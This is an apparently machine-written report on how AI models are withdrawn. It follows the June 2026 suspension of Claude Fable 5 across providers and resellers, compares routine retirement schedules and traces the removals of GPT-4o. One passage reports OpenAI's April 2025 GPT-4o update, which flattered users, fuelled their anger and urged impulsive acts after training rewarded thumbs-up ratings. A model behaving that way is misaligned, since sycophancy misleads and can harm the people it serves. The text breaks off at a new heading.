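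| Time (UTC) | After the letter | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:21, 12 June | 0 | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 00:50, 13 June | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page |
| 01:26 | 4 h 5 min | AWS posts its notice |
| 01:59 | 4 h 38 min | Anthropic's servers refuse the blogger's request |
| 02:25 | 5 h 4 min | A reseller supplied by AWS stops selling the model |
| 08:25 | 11 h 4 min | Netlify warns its customers that requests are failing |

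### Closing the routes

Anthropic announced the suspension about an hour before Fable 5 stopped responding. Its status notice went up at 00:50, according to the copy in Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, could still use Fable 5 in Claude's app at 01:01. He ran a script that sent the model the word "hi" about once a minute. Attempt 36 got a greeting, and attempt 37, at 01:59, got an error (Willison, *13th June 2026*, 2026).

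Willison tested only one account, so others may have lost access a little earlier or later. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the extra hour did no harm, but in a real emergency it would have given attackers an hour's warning.

AWS posted its notice in the middle of that hour. It reported Anthropic's request to revoke both models and told customers that they could go on using the others "in full confidence". An outage tracker kept a copy of the notice, Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). AWS didn't say when access would end. APIYI, a reseller that got Fable 5 from Bedrock, paused its own sales an hour after the notice and published the error that its callers were getting, in APIYI's *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026). Bedrock had therefore closed to at least that customer by 02:25.

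When a company near the top of the chain stops serving a model, it also closes routes it doesn't know about, so Anthropic and AWS didn't need to know that APIYI existed to cut off its access. A narrower order, such as a rule about users' nationality, would have been much harder to pass down. Anthropic deals with AWS, AWS deals with APIYI, and only APIYI deals with the people who send the prompts, so all three would have had to cooperate. Forrester's *Total Recall* describes the same difficulty. Even if Anthropic could have checked its own users, it would have had to make sure that its hosts, its resellers and their customers were checking theirs.

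GitHub suspended Fable 5 across Copilot on 12 June and left the other Claude models running. It had launched the model in ten places, including VS Code, its mobile app and its cloud agent, and could cut off access in all of them at once because their requests pass through its proxy. Developers who used their own Anthropic key in VS Code bypassed that proxy, but their requests went straight to Anthropic, which had also cut off access to the model.

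Vercel and Netlify, two web-hosting companies, each run an "AI gateway", a service that passes customers' requests to models from many providers. Vercel suspended Fable 5 for everyone and said it did not know "if or when" the model would return (*Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). Netlify posted its notice six and a half hours after Willison's script had failed. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify customers' requests were already failing by then.

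It is less clear how the other two big clouds handled the suspension. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's arrival on 9 June but not its suspension. The later feed, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), runs to mid-August and does not list its return. Google does announce planned removals in these notes. On 8 July, for example, it said it would stop serving xAI's Grok 4.1 in August. It may have written to Fable 5 customers directly.

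By late August, Microsoft had not added a note about the interruption to its Foundry launch post. On 29 June, while Fable 5 was still off, the company announced that Claude in Foundry was generally available and advertised "true frontier model choice". Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) remarked on the coincidence. Both clouds must have lost the model, because on 30 June Anthropic listed them among the places where it still had to switch Fable 5 back on. A withdrawal is complete only when the last route closes, but the notes don't give the time when either cloud lost access.

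Companies design status pages to report faults, which makes them an odd place to announce a deliberate withdrawal. The tracker Pingoru labelled the AWS notice a major incident, while a rival, IsDown, labelled the same text minor in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Netlify marked its incident "resolved" on 15 June, more than two weeks before anyone could use Fable 5 again.

### GitLab's menu

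GitLab sells a platform for storing, testing and releasing code. Its Duo Agent Platform includes a chat panel where users pick a model and give it tasks. On 13 June they could still pick Claude Fable there, but everyone who did got an error.

According to GitLab's incident ticket, *Duo* (2026), failed requests piled up in the service that runs the agents' tasks and set off alerts. Engineers attributed the failures to the export-control directive, which had made Fable 5 unavailable upstream. They then deployed a change that removed the model from the agent platform and from GitLab's gateway, the server that forwards requests to providers. Error rates fell and the alerts cleared. Users had to choose another model by hand both before and after the repair.

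GitLab's engineers didn't record how they first heard of the suspension. Anthropic had announced it publicly, so someone at GitLab may well have known on Friday night. Still, the model stayed on the menu long enough to cause "sustained error rates", according to the ticket, and GitLab fixed the problem with a software release. A company that can hide a model by changing a setting could have removed it from the menu in minutes.

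The withdrawal was still complete. GitLab users who could still select Fable 5 couldn't use it. Once a provider cuts off access, platforms that are slow to remove the model inconvenience their customers but don't keep it in use.

A slow or confused platform would matter for safety in one situation, when an engineer sees a model failing and has to decide whether it is broken or withdrawn. If it is broken, it makes sense to try again or send the request through another host, but if somebody has withdrawn it, the platform should stop.

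A platform could buy a model from two clouds and use software that moves traffic to the second whenever the first fails. If the clouds withdrew the model half an hour apart, the software would unintentionally keep it available for that half hour. This could have happened on 12 June, when AWS posted its notice 33 minutes before Anthropic's own servers refused Willison's request. If a withdrawal took days to spread, the same software could keep a dangerous model in use for most of that time.

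The pattern of errors helps distinguish a fault from a withdrawal. On 16 July, a fault at an upstream provider disrupted Copilot users' access to Fable 5 for four and a half hours. On average 1.4% of requests failed, and about 31% failed at the peak, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). After a withdrawal, every request to the withdrawn model fails, while the provider's other models work normally.

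A clear error message would let platforms respond more quickly. Willison's script got code 404 (not found), with a message recommending Opus 4.8 and linking to Anthropic's statement. APIYI's callers, whose requests went through Bedrock, got code 500 (unexpected internal error) and advice to try again, though their software had already tried three times. The web has a standard code, 451, for material that is unavailable for legal reasons, but neither error used it. If providers and hosts agreed on one code for withdrawn models, platforms could automatically remove a withdrawn model from their menus instead of looking for another host.

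### Running agents and their fallbacks

Fable 5 already had an automatic switch to Opus 4.8, but only for requests that the safeguards block. Anthropic turns the switch on by default in Claude's apps, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it.

When Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, switches from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the reply still appears under Fable 5's name. A staff member explained in the company's forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back* that the switch happens inside Anthropic and that users can see it only in their usage or billing breakdown.

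On 12 June Anthropic could in principle have sent every Fable 5 request to Opus 4.8 in the same way. Instead, its servers returned an error, and customers had to decide what to do next. That was probably the better choice for businesses. A company that requests a model by name may have tested its product only on that model, and the two models have different prices. An error at least alerts somebody to the change.

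The suspension's effect on customers depended on their software. People using a chat window picked another model from the menu. Programs with a fallback model in their code could switch to it and keep running. Programs with only Fable 5 in their code kept failing until someone edited them.

An agent works by sending the model a long series of requests, each of which includes the results of the previous step. Once Anthropic began refusing requests, an agent in the middle of a job would have had its next request fail, just as Willison's "hi" did. The files it had already changed would have stayed changed, and the rest of the work would have been left undone. Google Cloud advertises Fable 5 for agents that work "for days at a time", and Anthropic suspended the model late on a Friday, when few people were at their desks to notice.

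Handing such a job to an older model carries its own risk. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, engineers at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recall giving a database migration to an earlier Opus model. It finished the migration but left a series of subtle bugs. Anthropic published this customer story to promote Fable 5, but the worry is reasonable. If customers chose Fable 5 because other models couldn't do the job, an automatic fallback may give them finished work that they shouldn't trust, and stopping might be safer.

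The fallback also needs enough computing power for everyone who switches to it at once. Four minutes after Willison lost Fable 5, Anthropic logged elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the model it was telling people to use. The rush of users may have caused these errors, but the log copied by IsDown (2026) lists no cause and includes at least one fault with a Claude model on each of the previous five days, so the errors may have been unrelated.

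### Three days of use, and a year

The suspension seems to have affected most businesses little. Forrester's analysts thought that few had yet made significant use of Fable 5 in their products and services, and doubted that the suspension did much damage to enterprise teams. The limits on access at launch support this view. AWS started with two Bedrock regions and was opening access to accounts gradually. Its customers also had to agree to share their data with Anthropic, through a setting that at first had no button in the AWS console. In Copilot, the model was off for companies until an administrator turned it on.

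Exceptions included Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that the model might be built into internal tools, sales platforms or code-management systems, and told them to find those connections and reroute or disable them.

Mythos 5's users had a different complaint. Earlier in June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 additional organisations, many of which wanted to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that the halt left them less time to prepare. She also expected blunt restrictions to "push workarounds into less transparent channels". These are the judgements of someone who advises such companies, and nobody has estimated how much time or money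 they lost.

Individual users switched quickly and with some regret. Every, a company that publishes newsletters and makes software, asked its staff the next morning what they would use instead. One manager went back to Opus 4.8, while another manager and an engineer went back to OpenAI's Codex. Three people are too few to generalize from, but two of them took their work to Anthropic's biggest competitor. O'Brien and colleagues thought the prospect of losing users this way might deter a company from withdrawing a model at all.

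All of these people had been using something else on the Monday. Their old tools still worked and their settings were still there, so going back took little effort. A model would be much harder to remove after a year in use.

By then its name would be in a lot of code, some of it written by people who had since left. Developers would have adjusted their instructions to its behavior, and a replacement that scored just as well on tests could still work differently in their product. Forrester's analysts stress that this is why switching models takes engineering work. Many customers wouldn't know they depended on the model, because it would be inside software they had bought from somebody else. The analysts recommend asking each supplier to list the AI models in its products and to say whether it has tested a fallback.

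If the June order had come later, companies would also have handed more of their work to Fable 5. By late July, weeks after the model came back, Cognition was trusting it to run overnight, so an order then would have interrupted jobs that nobody was watching.

A model withdrawn a year after launch is easier to replace, because newer models can usually do the same work at least as well. In June, users had to switch to a weaker one. Google promises on its Fable 5 page not to retire the model before 8 June 2027, a year after launch, so customers who plan ahead should be preparing to switch around then anyway. A planned retirement gives them months to do so, rather than the single evening they get under an order like Lutnick's.

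The June suspension was an easy test of the chain from provider to customer because the model was new and stopping it broke very little. Anthropic stopped it in under five hours. The shutdown mechanism would work just as fast on a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year, but whoever had to use it would have much stronger reasons to wait and might want more evidence than a phone call from Amazon.

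The lessons customers took from the episode could make future withdrawals easier or limit their reach. Forrester's analysts advise customers to build software that can switch providers, test a fallback before they need it and list every workflow that depends on one model's name. If many companies did that, withdrawals would be less disruptive, and providers and officials would have less reason to hesitate. But the analysts also suggest running some models locally, out of anyone else's control, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* similarly recommends considering open models that a company can own. Each customer who follows this advice has a model that no provider or host can withdraw, which is sensible for the customer but reduces the reach of the next emergency order.

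### The return

Anthropic planned to bring Fable 5 back to its own products on 1 July, and then to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible".

At AWS, at least, Fable 5 returned at nearly the same time as on Anthropic's own service. Every's newsletter says Anthropic restored access at 3:30 Eastern time on 1 July, but not whether that was morning or afternoon. It was probably morning, because *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) was already reporting the return at 12:20 pm. In Japan, an engineer at the cloud consultancy Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 to a test message sent through Bedrock at 2:50 am Eastern. If both times are right, at least one route through Amazon's cloud was working 40 minutes before Anthropic restored its own service.

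However, the engineer's account, Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), describes a patchy recovery. Bedrock now listed the model in five regions, up from two at launch, but Stockholm, one of the original two, was missing. A request that Bedrock could route to any of three American regions worked, but requests through the worldwide version of that service failed, in one case with the same "unexpected error" that APIYI's callers had seen on the night of the suspension. Bedrock's newer entry point, Mantle, returned "does not exist" in all five regions. AWS's launch-day sample code had used Mantle and the worldwide service, so a customer who had copied either example on 9 June might have concluded on 1 July that Fable 5 was still banned.

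GitHub (2026) announced later on 1 July that Fable 5 was back in Copilot. Mythos 5 had begun returning earlier, but its return was slower. When Fable 5 went back on general sale, Anthropic was still negotiating over access to Mythos 5 for its remaining partners, at home and abroad.

Restoring access takes more work along the chain than removing it. AWS closed every route through Bedrock just by ceasing to serve the model, so APIYI's customers lost access whether or not APIYI acted. To reopen those routes, AWS had to restore each region and entry point, and then APIYI had to resume sales. GitLab had deleted Fable 5 from its software, so its engineers had to put it back. A platform that had left the model on its menu during the suspension would have had nothing to do, and its users could have selected Fable 5 again as soon as the host restored it.

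## Routine model retirements in GitHub Copilot and the clouds

Providers usually give more notice when they retire a model than the roughly one hour Fable 5's users had before they lost it in June. The provider names a date, recommends a successor and keeps the old model running in the meantime. These retirements are common. In 2026 GitHub announced the removal of at least 18 models from Copilot alone.

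Providers usually retire models to free up computing power. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to make room for new ones. GitHub had a similar reason for reducing its selection of models in April, when it announced in *Claude Opus 4.7 is generally available* (2026) that offering fewer models would make the service more reliable.

### How much warning each company gives

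Anthropic publishes its model retirement rules and dates together. OpenAI does the same in *Deprecations*, Google Cloud in *Partner model deprecations*, AWS in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* and Microsoft in its Foundry documentation.

| Company | Notice it promises or usually gives | Before the removal | A request afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | The model works as before | Fails with error 404 |
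| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | The model works as before | Fails, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity |
| Google Cloud (Claude models) | Usually 6 months | Existing customers only | Fails |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months, or 45 days for some models launched since 7 September 2026 | Existing customers only; the price of older models may rise | Fails, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider |
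| Microsoft Foundry | Retirement date set at launch, 18 months ahead | Existing customers only from month 12 | Fails with error 404 |

Anthropic divides a model's life into four stages. An active model has full support, and a legacy model no longer gets updates. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. After retirement, requests to the model fail. Anthropic now gives little more than its minimum notice. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus got about six months in 2025, but every model whose retirement it has announced since December 2025 has got 60 to 62 days.

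OpenAI's notice periods are longer. It gave developers exactly the six-month minimum for GPT-5, announcing on 11 June 2026 that the model would close on 11 December. On 30 October, however, someone complained on the OpenAI community forum that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027 "without required notice". If OpenAI first announced that date in October, it gave well under six months' notice.

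AWS calls a model's last period on Bedrock its Legacy period. A customer who leaves a Legacy model idle for 15 days may lose access to it early. Once an older model has been in Legacy for three months, its provider may raise the price, which pushes out customers who have put off moving. AWS's table also lists exceptions to the six months. In Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, Claude 3 Haiku entered Legacy on 10 October 2026 and had an end date of 13 November, 34 days later.

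In April Google Cloud moved the retirement of three Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October, and in September it changed Gemini retirement dates again. It can also retire previews of its own models at short notice. On 28 May it asked users of two Gemini image previews to switch before 17 July, 50 days later.

OpenAI can shorten its notice for safety or compliance reasons, but promises as much warning as is reasonably possible. Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement" if it finds compliance or security problems in a model. Anthropic makes no such exception to its 60 days' notice, but the June suspension showed that customers can't count on getting it.

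### What a program gets when its model is gone

Requests to a retired model fail with an error, and Anthropic, like AWS, leaves customers to switch to a newer model themselves.

Using a model name without a release date does not protect developers from a retirement. Anthropic will retire both the dated and undated names for Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, rather than pointing the undated name to a newer version. OpenAI has also shut down names that end in "latest", including `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` in July.

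An error message doesn't always explain why a model is unavailable. Slides by the developer quiver (2025) show Bedrock answering a request for Claude 2.1 with "This model version has reached the end of its life." That is much clearer than the "unexpected error" Bedrock returned to APIYI's callers on the night of the June suspension. Anthropic returns code 404 for retired models, and Willison's script got the same code that night, so a program that reads only the code can't distinguish a scheduled retirement from an emergency suspension.

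Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model on its own service, but advises those who use Claude through a cloud platform to look up the dates instead of relying on an email. People who use a model through another company's product depend on that company to pass on the warning. Make, a service for linking web applications into automated sequences, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any sequence using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless its owner chose a replacement. The cloud company DigitalOcean also emails its customers, and it may adjust its notice periods to fit the provider's.

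### Claude Opus 4.1, route by route

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and retired it a year later. Copilot's users had lost access months before the retirement, while Bedrock's customers could keep using the model for months afterward.

| Route | Start of notice | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 13 January 2026 | 17 February 2026 |
| Anthropic's own service, and the services it runs on AWS and Google Cloud | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
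| Microsoft Foundry | 5 June 2026, if it followed Anthropic | 5 August 2026 according to Anthropic; 19 October 2026 according to Microsoft |
| Amazon Bedrock | 8 July 2026 | 8 January 2027 |
| Google Cloud's own Claude service | Already deprecated by early November 2026 | Still on offer in early November 2026 |

GitHub (2026) dropped the model 169 days before Anthropic did. Bedrock will keep it for 156 days after Anthropic's retirement date, but only in three American regions. Anthropic has been allowed to charge more for it on Bedrock since 8 October. In *Claude Opus 4.1*, Google Cloud promised only to keep the model until at least 5 August. Google Cloud may still offer it for longer than Bedrock, because in early November Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* still listed the model as deprecated and left the retirement date to Google.

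The two retirement dates for Opus 4.1 on Foundry conflict. Anthropic runs the Claude service there and applies its own retirement dates, but in June Microsoft listed 19 October. Anthropic's date is more likely to be right, and Microsoft may not have updated its list. A customer who had read only Microsoft's schedule would have planned for a removal 75 days after Anthropic's date.

Claude Sonnet 4 was withdrawn in the same order. GitHub removed it on 6 May, Anthropic on 15 June and AWS on 14 October, and Google was still offering it in early November. The gap between GitHub and Anthropic was wider for Claude Opus 4. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of select Copilot models from Claude, OpenAI, and Gemini* (2025) scheduled that model for removal in October 2025, nearly eight months before Anthropic retired it.

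An agent platform can probably remove a model first because its users choose from a menu and can switch in seconds. A cloud host's customers need longer because they have written the model's name into their own software. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, from Copilot in February 2026. As of June 2026, Microsoft's schedule for Foundry kept the model available until March 2027, 13 months after its removal from Copilot. OpenAI shut it down in July 2026.

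Cloud hosts and resellers may withdraw a model before or after its provider retires it. Google shut down Claude 3 Opus on 1 August 2025, five months before Anthropic retired it. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists 30 November 2026 as the last day for Fable 5 on the T-Systems service, with Fable 5.1 as the replacement, although Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5 before June 2027. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, but Amazon scheduled its removal from Bedrock in Canada for 27 November 2026, 16 months later.

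### Copilot's notices in 2026

GitHub gave its users between 11 and 36 days' warning of the removals it scheduled in 2026, usually about half of what Anthropic gives.

| Models | Removal date | Days of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex | 17 February | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 May (first set for 1 May) | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 June | 25 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex | 5 June (first set for 1 June) | 35 |
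| Claude Opus 4.6 (fast) | 29 June | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Raptor Mini | 1 September | 32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, Kimi K2.7 Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 October | 29 |

The shortest warning, in *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)*, was for a faster version of a model that otherwise remained available. GitHub had labelled the fast version a preview in April, so users had some reason to expect that it wouldn't last. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users 25 days' notice, which is harder to justify because the model had been widely available for over a year.

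Several of these removals were partial. In May, GitHub said in *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* (2026) that GPT-5.2-Codex would stay in Copilot's code review, a feature that comments on proposed changes to a program. On the day of the removal, GitHub said in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) that GPT-5.2 was the model still available there. In September, GitHub kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 for individuals who had paid for a year, so that they would still have a Sonnet model. GitHub had announced in April that it would remove Opus 4.5 and 4.6 from the menu of its Pro+ plan for individuals "over the coming weeks", without giving a date. Business customers could expect to keep both models until September.

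GitHub can therefore remove a model by feature and by type of customer, which would be useful if it had to restrict one. So Copilot may still be using a model that no longer appears in the menu. An emergency withdrawal of GPT-5.2 in late June, for example, would have had to include code review.

A retired model disappears without any action by the customer, but a company's administrators may have to approve its replacement before employees can use it. They might want to check the price or the provider's data terms first. GitHub therefore warned in its notices that administrators might need to enable the suggested alternative. In the October notice, it addressed this warning to customers on its Business plan as well as its larger Enterprise customers. If administrators don't enable a replacement that needs approval, employees will find neither model in the menu on removal day. The same could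 happen in an emergency, when administrators would have no notice period in which to approve a fallback.

The replacements don't last long either. A team using Claude Opus 4 in October 2025 could have followed GitHub's first suggestion each time:

1. On 23 October 2025 it moved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1.
2. On 17 February 2026 it moved from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6.
3. On 1 September it moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7.
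4. On 2 October it moved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.

That makes four model changes in less than a year. The last came only a month after the third, and the team could have avoided it by choosing Opus 5 in September, since GitHub had also listed it as an alternative. Four changes are a minor nuisance for someone using a chat panel, but a company that tests every new model before its staff may use it would have had to repeat its tests each time.

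### How software copes with a replacement

Changing the model's name in a program is easy, but the program may then stop working. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 to customers leaving Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 let programs set a "temperature", a number that controls how random the model's answers are, but Anthropic's models from 4.7 onwards reject any value except the default. A program that sets a different value can therefore get an error on its first request if the customer changes only the model's name.

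Microsoft has published a six-phase process for moving applications to newer models, which news.baeke.info (2026) summarises. It warns that switching an application to a new model name can silently change how answers look, which fields they contain and how the model uses tools. Suppose a program reads invoices and expects the model to return the total as a number. If the new model returns "€1,200" instead of 1200, the request succeeds but the accounts may be wrong.

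Tests on saved examples can miss such faults, because real users send requests that the examples don't cover. Microsoft therefore recommends a canary rollout, in which the customer sends a small share of live traffic to the new model and watches for problems before moving the rest. In Microsoft's worked example, the customer chooses to keep two models in use for different work instead of switching completely, and so has two retirement dates to watch.

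This is a vendor's engineering advice, and it doesn't establish how often migrations go wrong. But the mechanism is plausible, and it explains why 60 days can be short for a business. The customer has to find each use of the old model, test the new one, adjust the instructions and monitor the new model in service. Anthropic helps with the first step by letting customers download their usage by model and API key. A company that uses Claude through a supplier's software has no API key and depends on the supplier to do this work.

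Switching models is harder for customers who have fine-tuned one, or trained it further on their own examples, because they have to repeat that training on the successor. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for removal on 23 October 2026 and suggested newer models to fine-tune instead. But it is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to start new training jobs there.

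Microsoft is more generous to such customers. In June it scheduled the ordinary version of GPT-4.1 to be retired from Foundry in October 2026, but planned to let customers run their fine-tuned versions until October 2027. This gives them time, but it also means that fine-tuned copies of a model can keep working for a year after the model is removed from the public list.

### How far a retirement resembles an emergency

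Regular retirements give GitHub some practice at removing a model from many editors and apps, and give customers some practice at finding every place where they depend on it. A team that has been through four replacements in a year has probably put the model's name in a setting that it can change in minutes. Such a team could have switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the evening of 12 June, provided its administrator had already allowed Opus 4.8.

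However, a customer with 60 days' notice can choose when to switch and can go back to the old model if the new one causes problems. In an emergency, the old model is gone before the customer can start testing a replacement. A routine retirement also usually comes with a recommended successor, though OpenAI listed none when it announced the end of its Sora 2 video models. Its video customers had six months to find another supplier.

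A provider that retires an old model frees computing power for newer ones and loses few customers, but one that withdraws its newest model in an emergency loses revenue and users. A long record of punctual retirements is therefore weak evidence that a company would withdraw a popular model on its own initiative.

Retirements also give the companies little practice in acting together. In June, AWS removed Fable 5 from Bedrock within hours at Anthropic's request. In a normal retirement, each company follows its own calendar, and Copilot's and Bedrock's removal dates for Opus 4.1 are nearly 11 months apart. Nobody has to make an urgent request, check that it is genuine or confirm that every region has complied. Providers and hosts could rehearse those steps on a model that is about to retire. They would agree to switch it off everywhere for a few minutes, and only the people running the exercise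 would know when.

The staggered dates could cause trouble if someone discovered a serious flaw in an old model, though they do little harm otherwise. In December 2026 Anthropic lists Opus 4.1 as retired, but the model still runs on Bedrock and perhaps on Google Cloud. To withdraw it completely, Anthropic would have to contact every host still serving it. It would also need an accurate list of those hosts, and the published schedules aren't reliable enough to provide one, as the conflicting dates for Foundry show.

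## Retiring models people want to keep: GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3

Developers who lose a coding model usually get a newer one that does the same work at least as well, so they have little reason to protest. But some users of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, wanted that particular model. OpenAI withdrew one version of it in April 2025, removed the whole model from ChatGPT in August, restored it within days, and removed it again in February 2026.

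### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o in ChatGPT with an updated version that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT adds to every conversation) to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

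The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers and making the kinds that score well more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model behaved slightly oddly. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it.

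This was close to the easiest kind of withdrawal. OpenAI went back to the previous week's version of the same model, few people could have grown attached to the new one in four days, and OpenAI made the change in its own app without another company's help. Developers whose programs named a dated snapshot, a frozen copy of the model, never received the update. Even so, many people may have talked to the flattering version before OpenAI withdrew it, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

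### Removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement (TechBriefly, *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month*, 2026). Throughout the dispute, developers could use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that programs use, and through Microsoft's cloud.

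The protesters valued the model for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the backlash and found that 402 (27%) expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion. Other people had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around its answers, and one described losing it without notice as "a huge blow to business". Only 93 posts expressed both attachment and practical dependence. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a model that felt "like a friend of my heart".

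Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini and has only partly checked its accuracy, so the small differences between these figures mean little.

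*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT generations, interprets the movement as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That is too simple, because somebody whose instructions stop working after a model change has an ordinary business complaint, and most posts in the smaller study contained no sign of attachment. OpenAI (2026) later conceded part of the protesters' case, explaining that paying users had needed more time to move creative work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

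In September OpenAI restricted GPT-4o, which it had just restored. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the app could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI could do this because it runs the app and can detect what a conversation is about. This was OpenAI's most precise measure against GPT-4o, because it could replace the model for someone in distress but not for someone drafting a sales email. It was also unpopular, and about a fifth of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand opposed this kind of interference with the model's behaviour.

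### The final removal, route by route

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had more of the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on those most people used. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

If ChatGPT still had 500 million users, 0.1% would be half a million people. That share understates demand, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so most users could not choose it.

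Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but ChatGPT users got 15 days. OpenAI gave developers 91 days' notice before it closed `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API's copy of the version in ChatGPT, and the older snapshots stayed available much longer.

| Route | Last day for GPT-4o | Days after ChatGPT dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary use | 13 February 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI's API, `chatgpt-4o-latest` | 17 February 2026 | 4 |
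| ChatGPT for businesses and universities, inside custom GPTs | 3 April 2026 | 49 |
| OpenAI's API, May 2024 snapshot | 23 October 2026 | 252 |
| OpenAI's API, August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 335 |
| Microsoft Foundry, May 2024 version | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 335 |
| Microsoft Foundry, customers' fine-tuned versions | 1 October 2027 (planned in June 2026) | 595 |

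OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives a later retirement date for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that organisations set up for their own purposes. OpenAI now dates its notice for the last API snapshots to 14 October 2026, which confirms the complaint on its forum about short notice. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason for the hurry, safety or otherwise.

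Microsoft set its own retirement dates for GPT-4o and changed them. An answer on Microsoft Learn listed 31 March 2026 for some deployments of the older versions and 1 October for others. In June, Microsoft listed 1 October for every version. By early December, the oldest version had a January 2027 date, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*, even though Microsoft's policy is that retirement dates "aren't extendable". The newest version may stay available longer, as the reseller Core42's *Model Deprecations and Retirements* page lists it until 14 April 2027.

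Thirteen days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, Microsoft told its existing customers that they could continue to fine-tune the model, or train it further (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Hundreds of them had already run trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, through their own versions.

These were businesses with software built on GPT-4o, and there is little sign that ChatGPT's users joined them. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, a category that includes both moving to the API and switching to a rival. Hashtag posts are a poor measure of what people do, since someone who set up an API account had no reason to announce it. But the move took some technical skill and meant paying for each request. After 17 February, it also meant using a different model, because OpenAI never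 published a snapshot of the GPT-4o that people had been using in ChatGPT in 2025. The newest version then available through the API dated from November 2024.

### Did OpenAI retire GPT-4o because it was unsafe?

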